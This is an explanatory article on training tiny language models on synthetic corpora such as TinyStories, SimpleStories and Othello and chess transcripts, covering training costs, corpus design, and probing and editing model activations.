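# Tiny language models trained on synthetic corpora as a low-cost way to study AI safety questions

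## How a tiny model is trained on a synthetic corpus

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions are good. The models behind commercial chatbots have many billions of parameters, and their developers train them on far more internet text than anyone could read or catalogue. As a result, if such a model can name the capital of France, nobody can easily find out how often that fact appeared in training or in what wording, and retraining the model without it would be enormously expensive.

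Some researchers in AI safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) work with tiny models, which have between about one million and a few hundred million parameters. They train these models from scratch, starting with random parameters, so everything a model learns comes from text the researcher chose. Often that text is a synthetic corpus, which is text produced by a program, a grammar or another language model under rules the researcher set. In Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age*, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University compared the strategy to sequencing the genome of a fruit fly instead of a human.

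### Predicting the next token

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and is still common in this work. OpenAI built it mainly on English, so it splits other languages into more tokens. For *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) translated 466 million tokens of English children's stories into Spanish, and the translations came to 718 million tokens.

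Training consists of guessing the next token over and over. Take a sentence opening from Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*: "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the real text continues with "food" and the model gave "food" a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The loss on a whole text of T tokens is the average:

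L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower loss means better prediction. Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of ln 10,000, about 9.2. Their best models reached 1.18, which is about the loss from guessing evenly among three or four tokens, since e^1.18 is about 3.3.

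Losses are comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025), a study of small models in Indian languages, compared Hindi models trained with different tokenizers. Models using OpenAI's general-purpose tokenizer reached a loss of 0.149, against 0.518 for those using a tokenizer made for Indian languages, yet a language model scored their stories lower (7.6 against 8.2 out of ten). Their loss was probably lower because the general-purpose tokenizer splits Hindi words into small fragments, and the later fragments of a word are easy to predict from the first ones.

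After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then moves the parameter a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Shilov and colleagues trained for one epoch, or one full pass through their corpus, which took 33,120 steps with 128 stories in each batch. They held back another 1% of the text as a test set, because a low loss on the training text could come from memorization.

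This long first phase is pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and updates them in the same way on a smaller, more specific set of text. Developers of commercial models use it to make a raw text predictor answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial model's behaviour came from fine-tuning or was already present after pretraining, whereas anyone who trains a tiny model controls both phases.

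### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current language models, including tiny ones, are transformers. The 64-million-parameter model that Shilov and colleagues trained on the bilingual stories is a typical small one. It first replaces each token with a list of 512 numbers from a lookup table. These lists then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its result to the list at every position in the text.

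The first part of each layer in this model is a set of 32 attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on every earlier position, then brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In a story about Lily, a head might carry information from her name to the point where the next word is "she" or "he". The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. It expands the position's 512 numbers into 2,048 hidden units, also called neurons, and compresses the result back to 512. After the last layer, the model compares the final 512 numbers with the vocabulary table to get a probability for every token.

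The intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text are called activations. They change with every text, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Researchers usually read a model's activations to find out what it represents, but they have to change its parameters to remove an ability permanently.

This model has a width of d = 512, so each layer has about 4d² attention parameters and 8d² MLP parameters. That makes 3.1 million per layer and 38 million for all twelve. The vocabulary table adds 50,257 × 512, or nearly 26 million, which is about two fifths of the total. Conventions differ on whether to count this table. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that the model Eldan and Li named TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters including the table.

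### Three kinds of synthetic corpus

In the first kind, a larger language model writes the text. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories in words that a three-year-old would understand. One prompt asked for the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. The story GPT-3.5 returned begins:

> Once upon a time, in an ancient house, there lived a girl named Lily.

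A larger model writes the training stories, using three words that a program picks at random for each one. Without the random words, the larger model keeps returning to the same few plots.

In the second kind, a program fills in a template or applies the rules of a grammar. A template such as "[name] was born in [city] in [year]. [pronoun] studied [subject]." yields, for instance:

> Nora Velasquez was born in Turin in 1968. She studied botany.

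Nora Velasquez does not exist, so a model that answers "Turin" to a question about her can only have learned it from this corpus. A grammar can also generate text, using nested rules that allow sentences of any depth. For example, a sentence is a noun phrase plus a verb phrase, and a noun phrase may contain another sentence.

The third kind is a transcript sampled from a game. At each turn a program lists the legal moves and picks one at random. Five moves of the board game Othello look like this:

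> F5 D6 C3 D3 C4

Each token names the square where a player puts a disc. The rules, the colours and the board itself appear nowhere in the text.

Mixed forms exist too. For *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) used openly available models of at most eight billion parameters to write three million fables, each from a template with six slots, including character, setting and conflict. Records of chess games between human players are a borderline case. They are real data, because people played the games and no researcher decided which openings would be popular. But chess is a closed domain with fully known rules, and a program can work out the exact position after any move, which is the property that matters for many experiments.

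### What control over the data buys

The main attraction of a synthetic corpus is ground truth, meaning facts about the data or the task that the researcher knows for certain because they built it. Interpretability research badly needs this. Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) observe in *Introducing SimpleStories* that someone studying the inside of a neural network has to work out what to look for and how to look for it at the same time. With Othello transcripts, the researcher already knows what to look for, because the position of every disc after every token can be calculated.

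Ground truth is less certain for text written by a language model than for a board position, because the researcher knows only what the prompt asked for, which may differ from what the story contains. In the later paper, Finke and colleagues tested this on SimpleStories, a corpus of two million English stories (with a Japanese counterpart) in which each story carries the labels from its prompt. Another language model, given 200 stories and the lists of possible labels, recovered the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5% and the style 14.5%. These rates are all well above chance, and Finke and colleagues treat them as lower bounds on label quality.

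Controlling the corpus also lets a researcher change one factor and keep the rest the same. Shilov and colleagues wanted to remove a model's Spanish while keeping its English, and to see how much labelling mistakes would hurt the result. They knew the language of every story, so they could mislabel a chosen share of the Spanish ones, retrain, and compare, whereas with web documents they would have had to estimate the true error rate.

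Repeating a training run helps show how much of a result is due to chance. Two runs on identical data still differ, because a random seed determines the starting parameters and usually the order of the text. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) shows how much this can matter in its experiments on conversations written by GPT-4. On a grammar test where guessing earns 50%, models that received the conversations in order of the child's age averaged 64.4% over three seeds, and models that received them in random order averaged 57.9%. But the scores in the first group had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Those models had trouble training at all, so this is an extreme case, but comparing a single run of each kind could easily have suggested a finding that was only luck. The low cost of tiny models makes repeat runs possible, but not every study does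 them. *Regional Tiny Stories*, whose experiments ran on a $1,500 computing grant, lists the lack of repeat runs among its limitations.

The last advantage is that researchers can search a tiny model's entire training corpus. A model pretrained on the web may have already seen a test question, or learned something the experimenters believed they had kept from it. Eldan and Li searched their training stories for overlap with a sample prompt and confirmed that the two shared no sequence of six tokens. Such a search catches repeated wording but misses paraphrases, and large generated corpora can also contain unexpected material. Finke and colleagues found duplicates, garbled characters and graphic violence in TinyStories, a corpus intended for toddlers.

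### What a run costs

The original motive for TinyStories was to avoid the cost of large experiments. Eldan, a mathematician by training, said on *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *The Tiny Model Revolution* that he had grown frustrated because ideas came easily but almost every one took a large experiment to check. Li recalled that image-model researchers had long had small standard datasets on which a decent model could be trained in a day at most, and wanted the same for language.

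A simple rule gives the computation a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule leaves out the work of comparing positions in attention, which is minor when texts are short.

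Training the bilingual model of Shilov and colleagues takes about 6 × 64 million parameters × 1.2 billion tokens, or 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. No training run sustains that speed, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% of peak for Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, on newer chips. At 40%, the A100 does about 125 trillion operations per second and would train the bilingual model in roughly an hour. The model's token count follows a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so an eight-billion-parameter model would need about 16,000 hours on the same chip.

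An hour is an optimistic estimate. Shilov and colleagues padded short stories with filler to 512 tokens, so their 33,120 steps covered about 2.2 billion positions. Unless the code skips the filler, the estimate rises to nearly two hours. Tiny models also usually run below 40% of peak speed, because their small matrices leave much of the chip idle. In *TinyScaleLab Update*, Bakshi (2025) timed four models on one A100 over a single pass through 1.03 billion tokens of TinyStories. The last column below applies the compute rule to those timings, excluding the input vocabulary table because the models look up its entries instead of multiplying by them.

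| Parameters | Hours | Cost | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.32 | $0.25 | about 5% |
| 25 million | 0.35 | $0.27 | about 26% |
| 60 million | 0.54 | $0.41 | about 42% |
| 125 million | 1.10 | $0.84 | about 50% |

The 25-million-parameter model has five times as many parameters as the smallest but took only two minutes longer. Near the top of the range, a well-prepared run can match or beat the 40% assumption. However, short tests overstate the speed of a full run. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), an account of training a 135-million-parameter model on a single Nvidia L20, reports about 49,000 tokens per second in optimized short runs but an average of 38,500 over the initial full run, which processed ten billion tokens in about 72 hours.

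One pass through the corpus is seldom enough. Bakshi recalled needing 20 passes before a 60-million-parameter model wrote passable stories, which would take eleven hours and cost about eight dollars at the speed in the table. That time is within the limits given in the research papers. Finke and colleagues report training every SimpleStories model within 12 hours on one A100, and Eldan and Li report training theirs within 30 hours on an older V100.

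Most of the compute goes to repeating the training run. The work on child-directed speech tried seven learning rates to choose one for its GPT-2 models, then ran its main experiments with three seeds. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) is a more extreme case. It used a 30-million-parameter model that trains in 24 minutes on one Google TPU v4 chip, but its experiments took 6,841 runs, or 2,736 chip-hours, which is almost four months on a single chip.

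Making the corpus can also cost more than training on it. Templates and random games cost almost nothing, since an ordinary computer can produce millions of them. Text from a larger model is priced per token, and Eldan mentioned about a million calls to OpenAI's models for TinyStories. Finke and colleagues call their own procedure comparatively cost-effective, partly because they asked for several stories per call, but they give no figure. They used GPT-4o-mini, for which OpenAI charged 60 cents per million output tokens in 2024. Two million English stories averaging 225 words come to nearly 600 million tokens, so the output alone would have cost about $350. That is roughly 400 times what Bakshi paid for a single pass with the largest of the four models.

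## What children's stories show about small models and simple data

Until 2023, tiny models such as GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small, with about 125 million parameters each, could rarely write coherent English for more than a few words. Eldan and Li considered two explanations. English itself might be too complex for a model of that size, or the training text might be too broad, because a model that learns from the web has to store facts about football, law and chemistry in the same parameters it needs for grammar. They could distinguish between these using TinyStories, whose stories contain grammar, dialogue and everyday cause and effect but very little general knowledge.

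### The TinyStories experiment

For each prompt, a program randomly drew a verb, a noun and an adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words. It also drew some story features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. If the list holds equal numbers of each type of word, it allows 500 × 500 × 500, or 125 million, combinations, so most stories had a unique combination.

Eldan and Li released models with 1 to 33 million parameters. To compare models, they wrote about 50 story openings, many ending mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 then marked the completions out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening, as if a pupil had written them. A TinyStories model with eight layers and a width of 512 (about 25 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary table) scored 8.3 for grammar and 9.0 for consistency. GPT-2 large,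 with 774 million parameters, scored 6.4 and 6.0.

The best-known comparison is with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Eldan and Li give no average scores for it, so the comparison relies on sample texts. In one, Tom serves Jane soup and she makes a face. In the continuation from a TinyStories model with 28 million parameters, Jane finds the soup too bitter, and Tom apologises and offers her bread and cheese. In GPT-2 XL's continuation, Tom scowls and tells her "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter".

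The comparison favours the small model, which was trained only on children's stories, while GPT-2 XL was trained on web text. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training stories and may score prose like its own more highly. On short factual prompts the larger model sometimes does better. When a prompt has Tom ask his mother what language people speak in France, GPT-2 XL continues with French and the 28-million-parameter model with English. Even so, the experiment shows that a model far smaller than GPT-2 small can write coherent English if the subject matter is narrow enough.

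A model this fluent on such a narrow corpus might be copying its training data, so Eldan and Li tested for this. They cut off 100 training stories after about 40% and had their models finish them. The new endings shared few word pairs with the originals, and most of their four- and five-token sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. This is good evidence against copying, including copying with the names changed. Eldan and Li could not rule out that the models reuse whole plots with new details, because it is hard to measure whether two plots match.

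They also varied the shape of the models. They concluded that width, the length of the list of numbers at each position, matters more for facts, and depth, the number of layers, matters more for keeping track of a story. The evidence on facts is thin, since it comes from nine factual prompts and six context prompts. The GPT-4 scores are a better guide to depth. Doubling the width adds as many parameters to the layers as quadrupling the depth, so some of the models form pairs with equal numbers of parameters in their layers, though the wider model of each pair has a larger vocabulary table. The last column comes from models that learned to follow instructions placed before each story.

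| Parameters in layers | Width and depth | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 64 wide, 8 layers | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.4 million | 128 wide, 2 layers | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 1.6 million | 128 wide, 8 layers | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 1.6 million | 256 wide, 2 layers | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 12.6 million | 512 wide, 4 layers | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 12.6 million | 1,024 wide, 1 layer | 7.8 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
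| 25 million | 512 wide, 8 layers | 8.3 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 25 million | 1,024 wide, 2 layers | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

Only the one-layer model does clearly worse than its partner, especially at following instructions. A one-layer model applies attention once, to tokens without context, while a second layer can use positions that have already gathered information from other tokens. Beyond two layers, the case for more depth is modest. At 25 million parameters, depth helps consistency more than grammar, as Eldan and Li concluded, but in the two smallest pairs the wider model is slightly better at everything.

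### Three meanings of "simple"

Researchers often describe TinyStories as a corpus of simple children's stories, and some have suggested that childlike language is what lets such small models write coherently. Eldan and Li did not claim this, and the word "simple" covers at least three properties of a text:

- A text has a simple vocabulary if it uses few words and common ones.
- A text is readable if people find it easy. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs as 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.
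- A text is statistically predictable if the words so far leave little doubt about the next one. A rough measure is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n tokens) in a corpus of fixed size. Fewer different sequences mean more repetition.

A random list of words from the TinyStories vocabulary is simple in the first sense, but no model could get its loss on such a list below ln 1,500, or about 7.3 per word. A legal clause that appears unchanged in thousands of contracts is hard to read, but a model can predict the rest of it almost perfectly after the first few words.

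Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested which property matters. They followed the TinyStories recipe with the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make two corpora. For LlamaTales-Jr, they asked for words a five-year-old would understand. For LlamaTales-GRE, they asked for stories for college graduates and drew the required words from vocabulary for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam. The story features stayed the same. For contrast, they used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Each corpus had roughly a billion tokens, and a larger Llama model rated the texts' coherence from 1 to 100.

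| Corpus | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Different words | Different 4-grams | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 64,000 | 88 million | 90 |
| LlamaTales-Jr | 2.2 | 150,000 | 110 million | 90 |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 9.6 | 320,000 | 161 million | 94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 5.1 million | 574 million | 77 |

The GRE stories are nearly as hard to read as the web pages but much more repetitive. If small models needed readable text, they should do badly on both.

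Small models did well on the GRE stories. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models with up to 33 million parameters, not counting vocabulary tables, and had them continue the openings of stories held out of training. On GRE openings, the largest GRE model was about as coherent as Llama-3.1-70B, which has roughly two thousand times as many parameters. The GRE models also learned faster. They exceeded a coherence score of 85 after one pass through the corpus, while the models trained on children's stories started lower and needed more passes. To compare corpora, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick divided the coherence of a model's output by the coherence of its training text. This "learnability ratio" was close to 1 for all the synthetic corpora and clearly lower for web text.

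A small model can therefore learn to write coherently without readable training text. The experiment cannot separate the effect of readability from that of vocabulary, because the GRE corpus changed both. The evidence that predictability is the true cause is weaker than the evidence against readability. Every predictable corpus in the study came from a language model and every unpredictable one from the web, so the tidiness of machine prose or the narrow range of subjects could explain the gap equally well. Among the three story corpora, the GRE stories have the most varied sequences, yet the models learned them fastest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if predictability were the cause.

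Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, kept the subject matter fixed instead. They had a language model rewrite two billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in plainer English, paragraph by paragraph, and trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on each version. Shrinking the model hurt prediction less on the plain version. That version also had about half as many different words, so the benefit may not come from readability. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the two kinds of model scored nearly the same. The smallest models scored 67.4 with the original text and 67.1 with the plain text. Without fine-tuning, the original text gave better results on some tests of knowledge. On easy school science questions, the 256-million-parameter models scored 42% with the original text and 39% with the plain text. Velasco and Roque used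 one random seed for pretraining, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The comparison with children also fails for language, because synthetic conversations contain fewer of the sentence fragments that children hear. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared real conversations with TinyDialogues, the GPT-4 conversations from the earlier work on child-directed speech. The vocabulary was similar, but 31% to 46% of real utterances were fragments without a predicate. The share was below 5% in the synthetic conversations, except those with a two-year-old, where it was 30%.

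Whatever makes these corpora easy to learn, the resulting ability is narrow. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that their GRE models became much less coherent when they continued a children's story, although the same generator had written both corpora. Feng and Frank (2026) found a similar pattern with real speech. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, they trained small models on 100,000 words from the home recordings of one child at a time. Each model predicted speech around its own child better than speech around other children, and about 95% of the difference came from words missing from its training data. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words reproduced most of the pattern across children. A high score on held-out stories is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles other text.

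### What SimpleStories repaired

TinyStories is repetitive despite the random words included in its prompts. Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of its stories and "there was a little" in 28%. The stories also have no labels, so a researcher who wants only those about betrayal has to search for them. Finke and colleagues created SimpleStories to address both problems.

The labels in SimpleStories record the theme, topic, style and narrative feature that each prompt specified. One prompt might ask for a lyrical story about responsibility that involves secret societies and contains an inner monologue. Half the prompts also require a particular grammatical feature, and a third of them specify a type of author, such as "someone evil". With AI safety research in mind, Finke and colleagues included themes such as deception, scheming, cooperation and long-term thinking. They also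 asked for each story to begin with a given part of speech and letter, for instance a noun starting with p. This varies the stories from the first word and helps prevent stock openings.

The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories. Sentence structure is also less repetitive in SimpleStories than in TinyStories. Finke and colleagues listed the hundred most common sequences of six parts of speech in each corpus. Every TinyStories story they sampled contained at least one of that corpus's sequences, compared with 89% for SimpleStories. SimpleStories is slightly harder to read, at grade 3.1 by the Flesch–Kincaid formula, compared with 2.6 for TinyStories.

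Finke and colleagues also built a tokenizer with 4,096 tokens, which treats common word parts such as "un" and "ing" as units. Their models range from 1.25 to 35 million parameters, and the largest would have 65 million with GPT-2's tokenizer. A language model judged 200 stories from each model, and they report higher scores than for TinyStories-33M, which has 68 million parameters in total, although the older model nearly matched their best one on grammar.

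Finke and colleagues describe their result as better sample efficiency, which normally means learning more from the same amount of text. Their scores mainly show better writing from fewer parameters, and much of that improvement comes from the tokenizer. Replacing GPT-2's tokenizer with their new one, on the same stories, raised coherence scores by 27 points out of 100. They did not train a tokenizer for TinyStories, so it is uncertain how much the stories themselves contribute to the improvement.

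The evidence on interpretability is more direct. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each corpus, using a type of MLP whose effect can be read from its parameters without running the model on any text. Ignoring attention, they obtained a table of about ten million entries, each giving how strongly one token promotes another as the next token. They then sorted the 10,000 most extreme entries. In both models, many of these joined two pieces of one word, such as "anx" and "iety", but the TinyStories model had many more that joined whole words. Its strongest entry linked the start of a text to "once", and the entry linking "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. Another 6 to 10% of its extreme entries involved garbled characters in the corpus, such as œ and €, probably caused by an encoding error.

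Researchers who study the TinyStories model therefore put some of their effort into explaining the effects of GPT-3.5's habits and a file error. SimpleStories removes much of this problem. It is harder to establish whether its models are easier to understand overall, and Finke and colleagues say there is still no good substitute for a researcher's own judgement of that.

### Traces of the generating model

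Newer generators have stock phrases and plots of their own. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models using plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of just eleven words appeared in 88% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% and the name Elias in 26.5%, and Elias was some 900 times more frequent there than in contemporary novels. One of the four models was OLMo 3, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The words were rare in its pretraining text, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used to refine it after pretraining contained any of them. Words can therefore be far more common in a generator's output than in its training data, and the only reliable way to find such patterns is to examine the output.

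The obvious remedies work only partly. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories from ten models resembled one another more than human stories did, and that neither more random sampling nor instructions to avoid certain content helped much. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which covers 20 models and nearly 45,000 stories, found that banning the most common names merely makes other names common. A method that proposes names, checks them against a running record and rejects overused ones cut the concentration of names by 95%, but the plots still converged unless the prompts were varied. SimpleStories has some of the same repetition. Although its prompts supplied a list of names, "a girl named Mia" still appears in 3% of the stories.

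A tiny model learns the habits of its corpus as part of the language. If most keepers in the corpus live in lighthouses, the model may link "keeper" and "lighthouse" as firmly as it links "once" and "upon". A researcher who finds that link has to check the corpus before concluding that it shows how models represent people and their work.

### Questions within reach of a story model

Stories are useful for studying how models handle language and keep text coherent over short stretches. To continue a story well, a model has to work out who "she" is, remember that the apple has left the bag, and have a frightened child run to her mother. Researchers can study how a model does these things, or try to remove one labelled kind of story from what it has learned. The labels also let researchers test whether a model represents the theme of a whole story. Finke and colleagues trained probes (small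 classifiers that read a model's activations) to recover the labels. For all but the smallest model, the probes did better than the language model that had guessed the labels from the text. *Stories in Space* (2026) used five of the style labels to study a much larger model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

Children's stories are poorly suited to studying stored knowledge. Lily's cat may be black in one story and white in the next, so a model has no lasting fact about Lily to learn. The stories are also too short for work on long documents, and they contain no programming or advanced science. These limits come from the choice of stories, since a synthetic corpus can also contain facts. For example, the corpus in *It's All Training* (2026) derives from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and the smallest model trained on it has 56 million parameters.

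The themes most obviously relevant to AI safety, such as deception, need particular care. A probe can learn to recognise SimpleStories stories in which one character lies to another, but the model processing them is only predicting the next word, not trying to mislead anyone. A probe that detects stories about lying may therefore fail to detect when a model itself gives a false answer.

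## Board games: representing the board and predicting legal moves

A model that continues a game transcript with a legal move may track where the pieces are, or it may rely on shallower patterns, such as which squares players tend to use at each stage of the game. An internal representation of the state underlying a text is called a world model. In a board game, that state is the position of the pieces, which researchers know after every move, so they can check whether learning to predict a text leads a model to represent what the text is about.

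A high rate of legal moves does not settle the question. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show why with a variant of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose the board has six rows and holds two discs:

- In position A, both discs are in column 4.
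- In position B, one disc is in column 1 and the other in column 7.

Every column is open in both A and B, so the legal moves are the same. But if the next five discs all go into column 4, the fifth is illegal in A, where the column is already full, and legal in B. A model that treated A and B as one position would still be right about which next moves are legal, and its mistake would show only at the fifth disc. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

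### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the occupied squares is not enough to determine which moves are legal.

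In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and a width of 512, or about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and the tokens don't indicate which squares are neighbours. On games held out of training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

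Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorize them all, but Li and colleagues tested for memorization anyway. They chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of the game tree), and trained a new model on 20 million games from the rest. Its error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it could not have seen. Some of the same positions may have come up in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board, but the model never receives a board as input. The control therefore rules out recall of whole games, but it does not show how the model predicts legal moves.

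Li and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to test whether they represented the board. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and choose the answer with the largest sum. These had an error rate above 20% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine activations nonlinearly, had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, or about one wrong square per board.

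A flexible probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so its success could reveal little about the model. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a model with random parameters, and its error rate stayed above 25%. Training had therefore made the board much easier to read from the activations. But information can be present in a model without affecting its output, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the board to predict moves.

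They answered that by editing the model's activations. They took a partial game, picked one square, and calculated which moves would be legal if that square were in a different state, for example if a white disc were black. Then they left the transcript unchanged and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe gave the new state for that square. Later layers still drew on unedited information from earlier moves and tended to restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each following layer. Finally, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

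Across 1,000 such cases, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the unedited model's predictions were judged against the altered board. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and there the edited model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This second result is the best evidence in the study because the model's predictions followed the rules of capture on boards that no game in the training data could have produced.

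### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to label pieces as black or white, rather than relative to the current player. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model to classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the current player. These probes were 99.6% accurate at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

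The categories make sense for Othello, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once each disc counts as one's own or the opponent's. A little algebra shows why the original question needed a nonlinear probe. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then:

disc is black if s × t = +1, and white if s × t = −1

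A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of s and t but not their product, and no weighted sum separates the two cases. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product. This explanation also fits the size of the linear probes' error. On average about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 53% + 47%/2 of the time, or about 76%. Both teams measured close to that accuracy with linear probes for black and white.

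A linear code also makes editing simple. To turn an opposing disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This single addition left 0.10 errors per case, about as few as the earlier procedure, which required repeated adjustments. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors per case. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the mine-and-yours code and found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello model.

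The model's internal board explains only part of its behavior. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board first became correct with the layer at which the legal moves did. In the second half of a game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. By then most squares are full and a growing share of the empty ones are legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, only some of which use the board.

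### Chess and a wider range of models

Both teams had less success with a second Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on games between people. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even the nonlinear probes misread about six squares per board. The training set, about 140,000 games, may have been too small. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this by training models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The models read each game one character at a time. The smaller model, with 25 million parameters, took 72 hours to train on one consumer graphics card.

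The larger model has 50 million parameters and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes using the mine-and-yours scheme identified the contents of the board's squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for a model with random parameters. Karvonen also found a piece the model was about to move, deleted its representation from the activations, and sampled new moves. On a board without that piece, 92% of the edited model's moves were legal, compared with 40.5% of the unedited model's.

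The second figure is low partly by design, since the unedited model keeps predicting moves for the missing piece. Suppressing those moves would raise the legal rate even if the model had no representation of the board. But the edit did more than suppress them, because the edited model sometimes moved another of its own pieces onto the deleted piece's square, which is legal only if that square is empty. The edit also made other pieces less distinct to the probe, so its effects were not limited to one square.

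Human games contain information that random games lack, such as the players' skill. Karvonen found that a linear probe could distinguish players with Elo ratings below 1550 from stronger players rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% for the random model. He then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 17% to 43%. Without the addition, the model probably predicted weak moves because random openings resemble weak players' games.

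Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to models with seven billion parameters. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not it had first been trained on ordinary text. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%.

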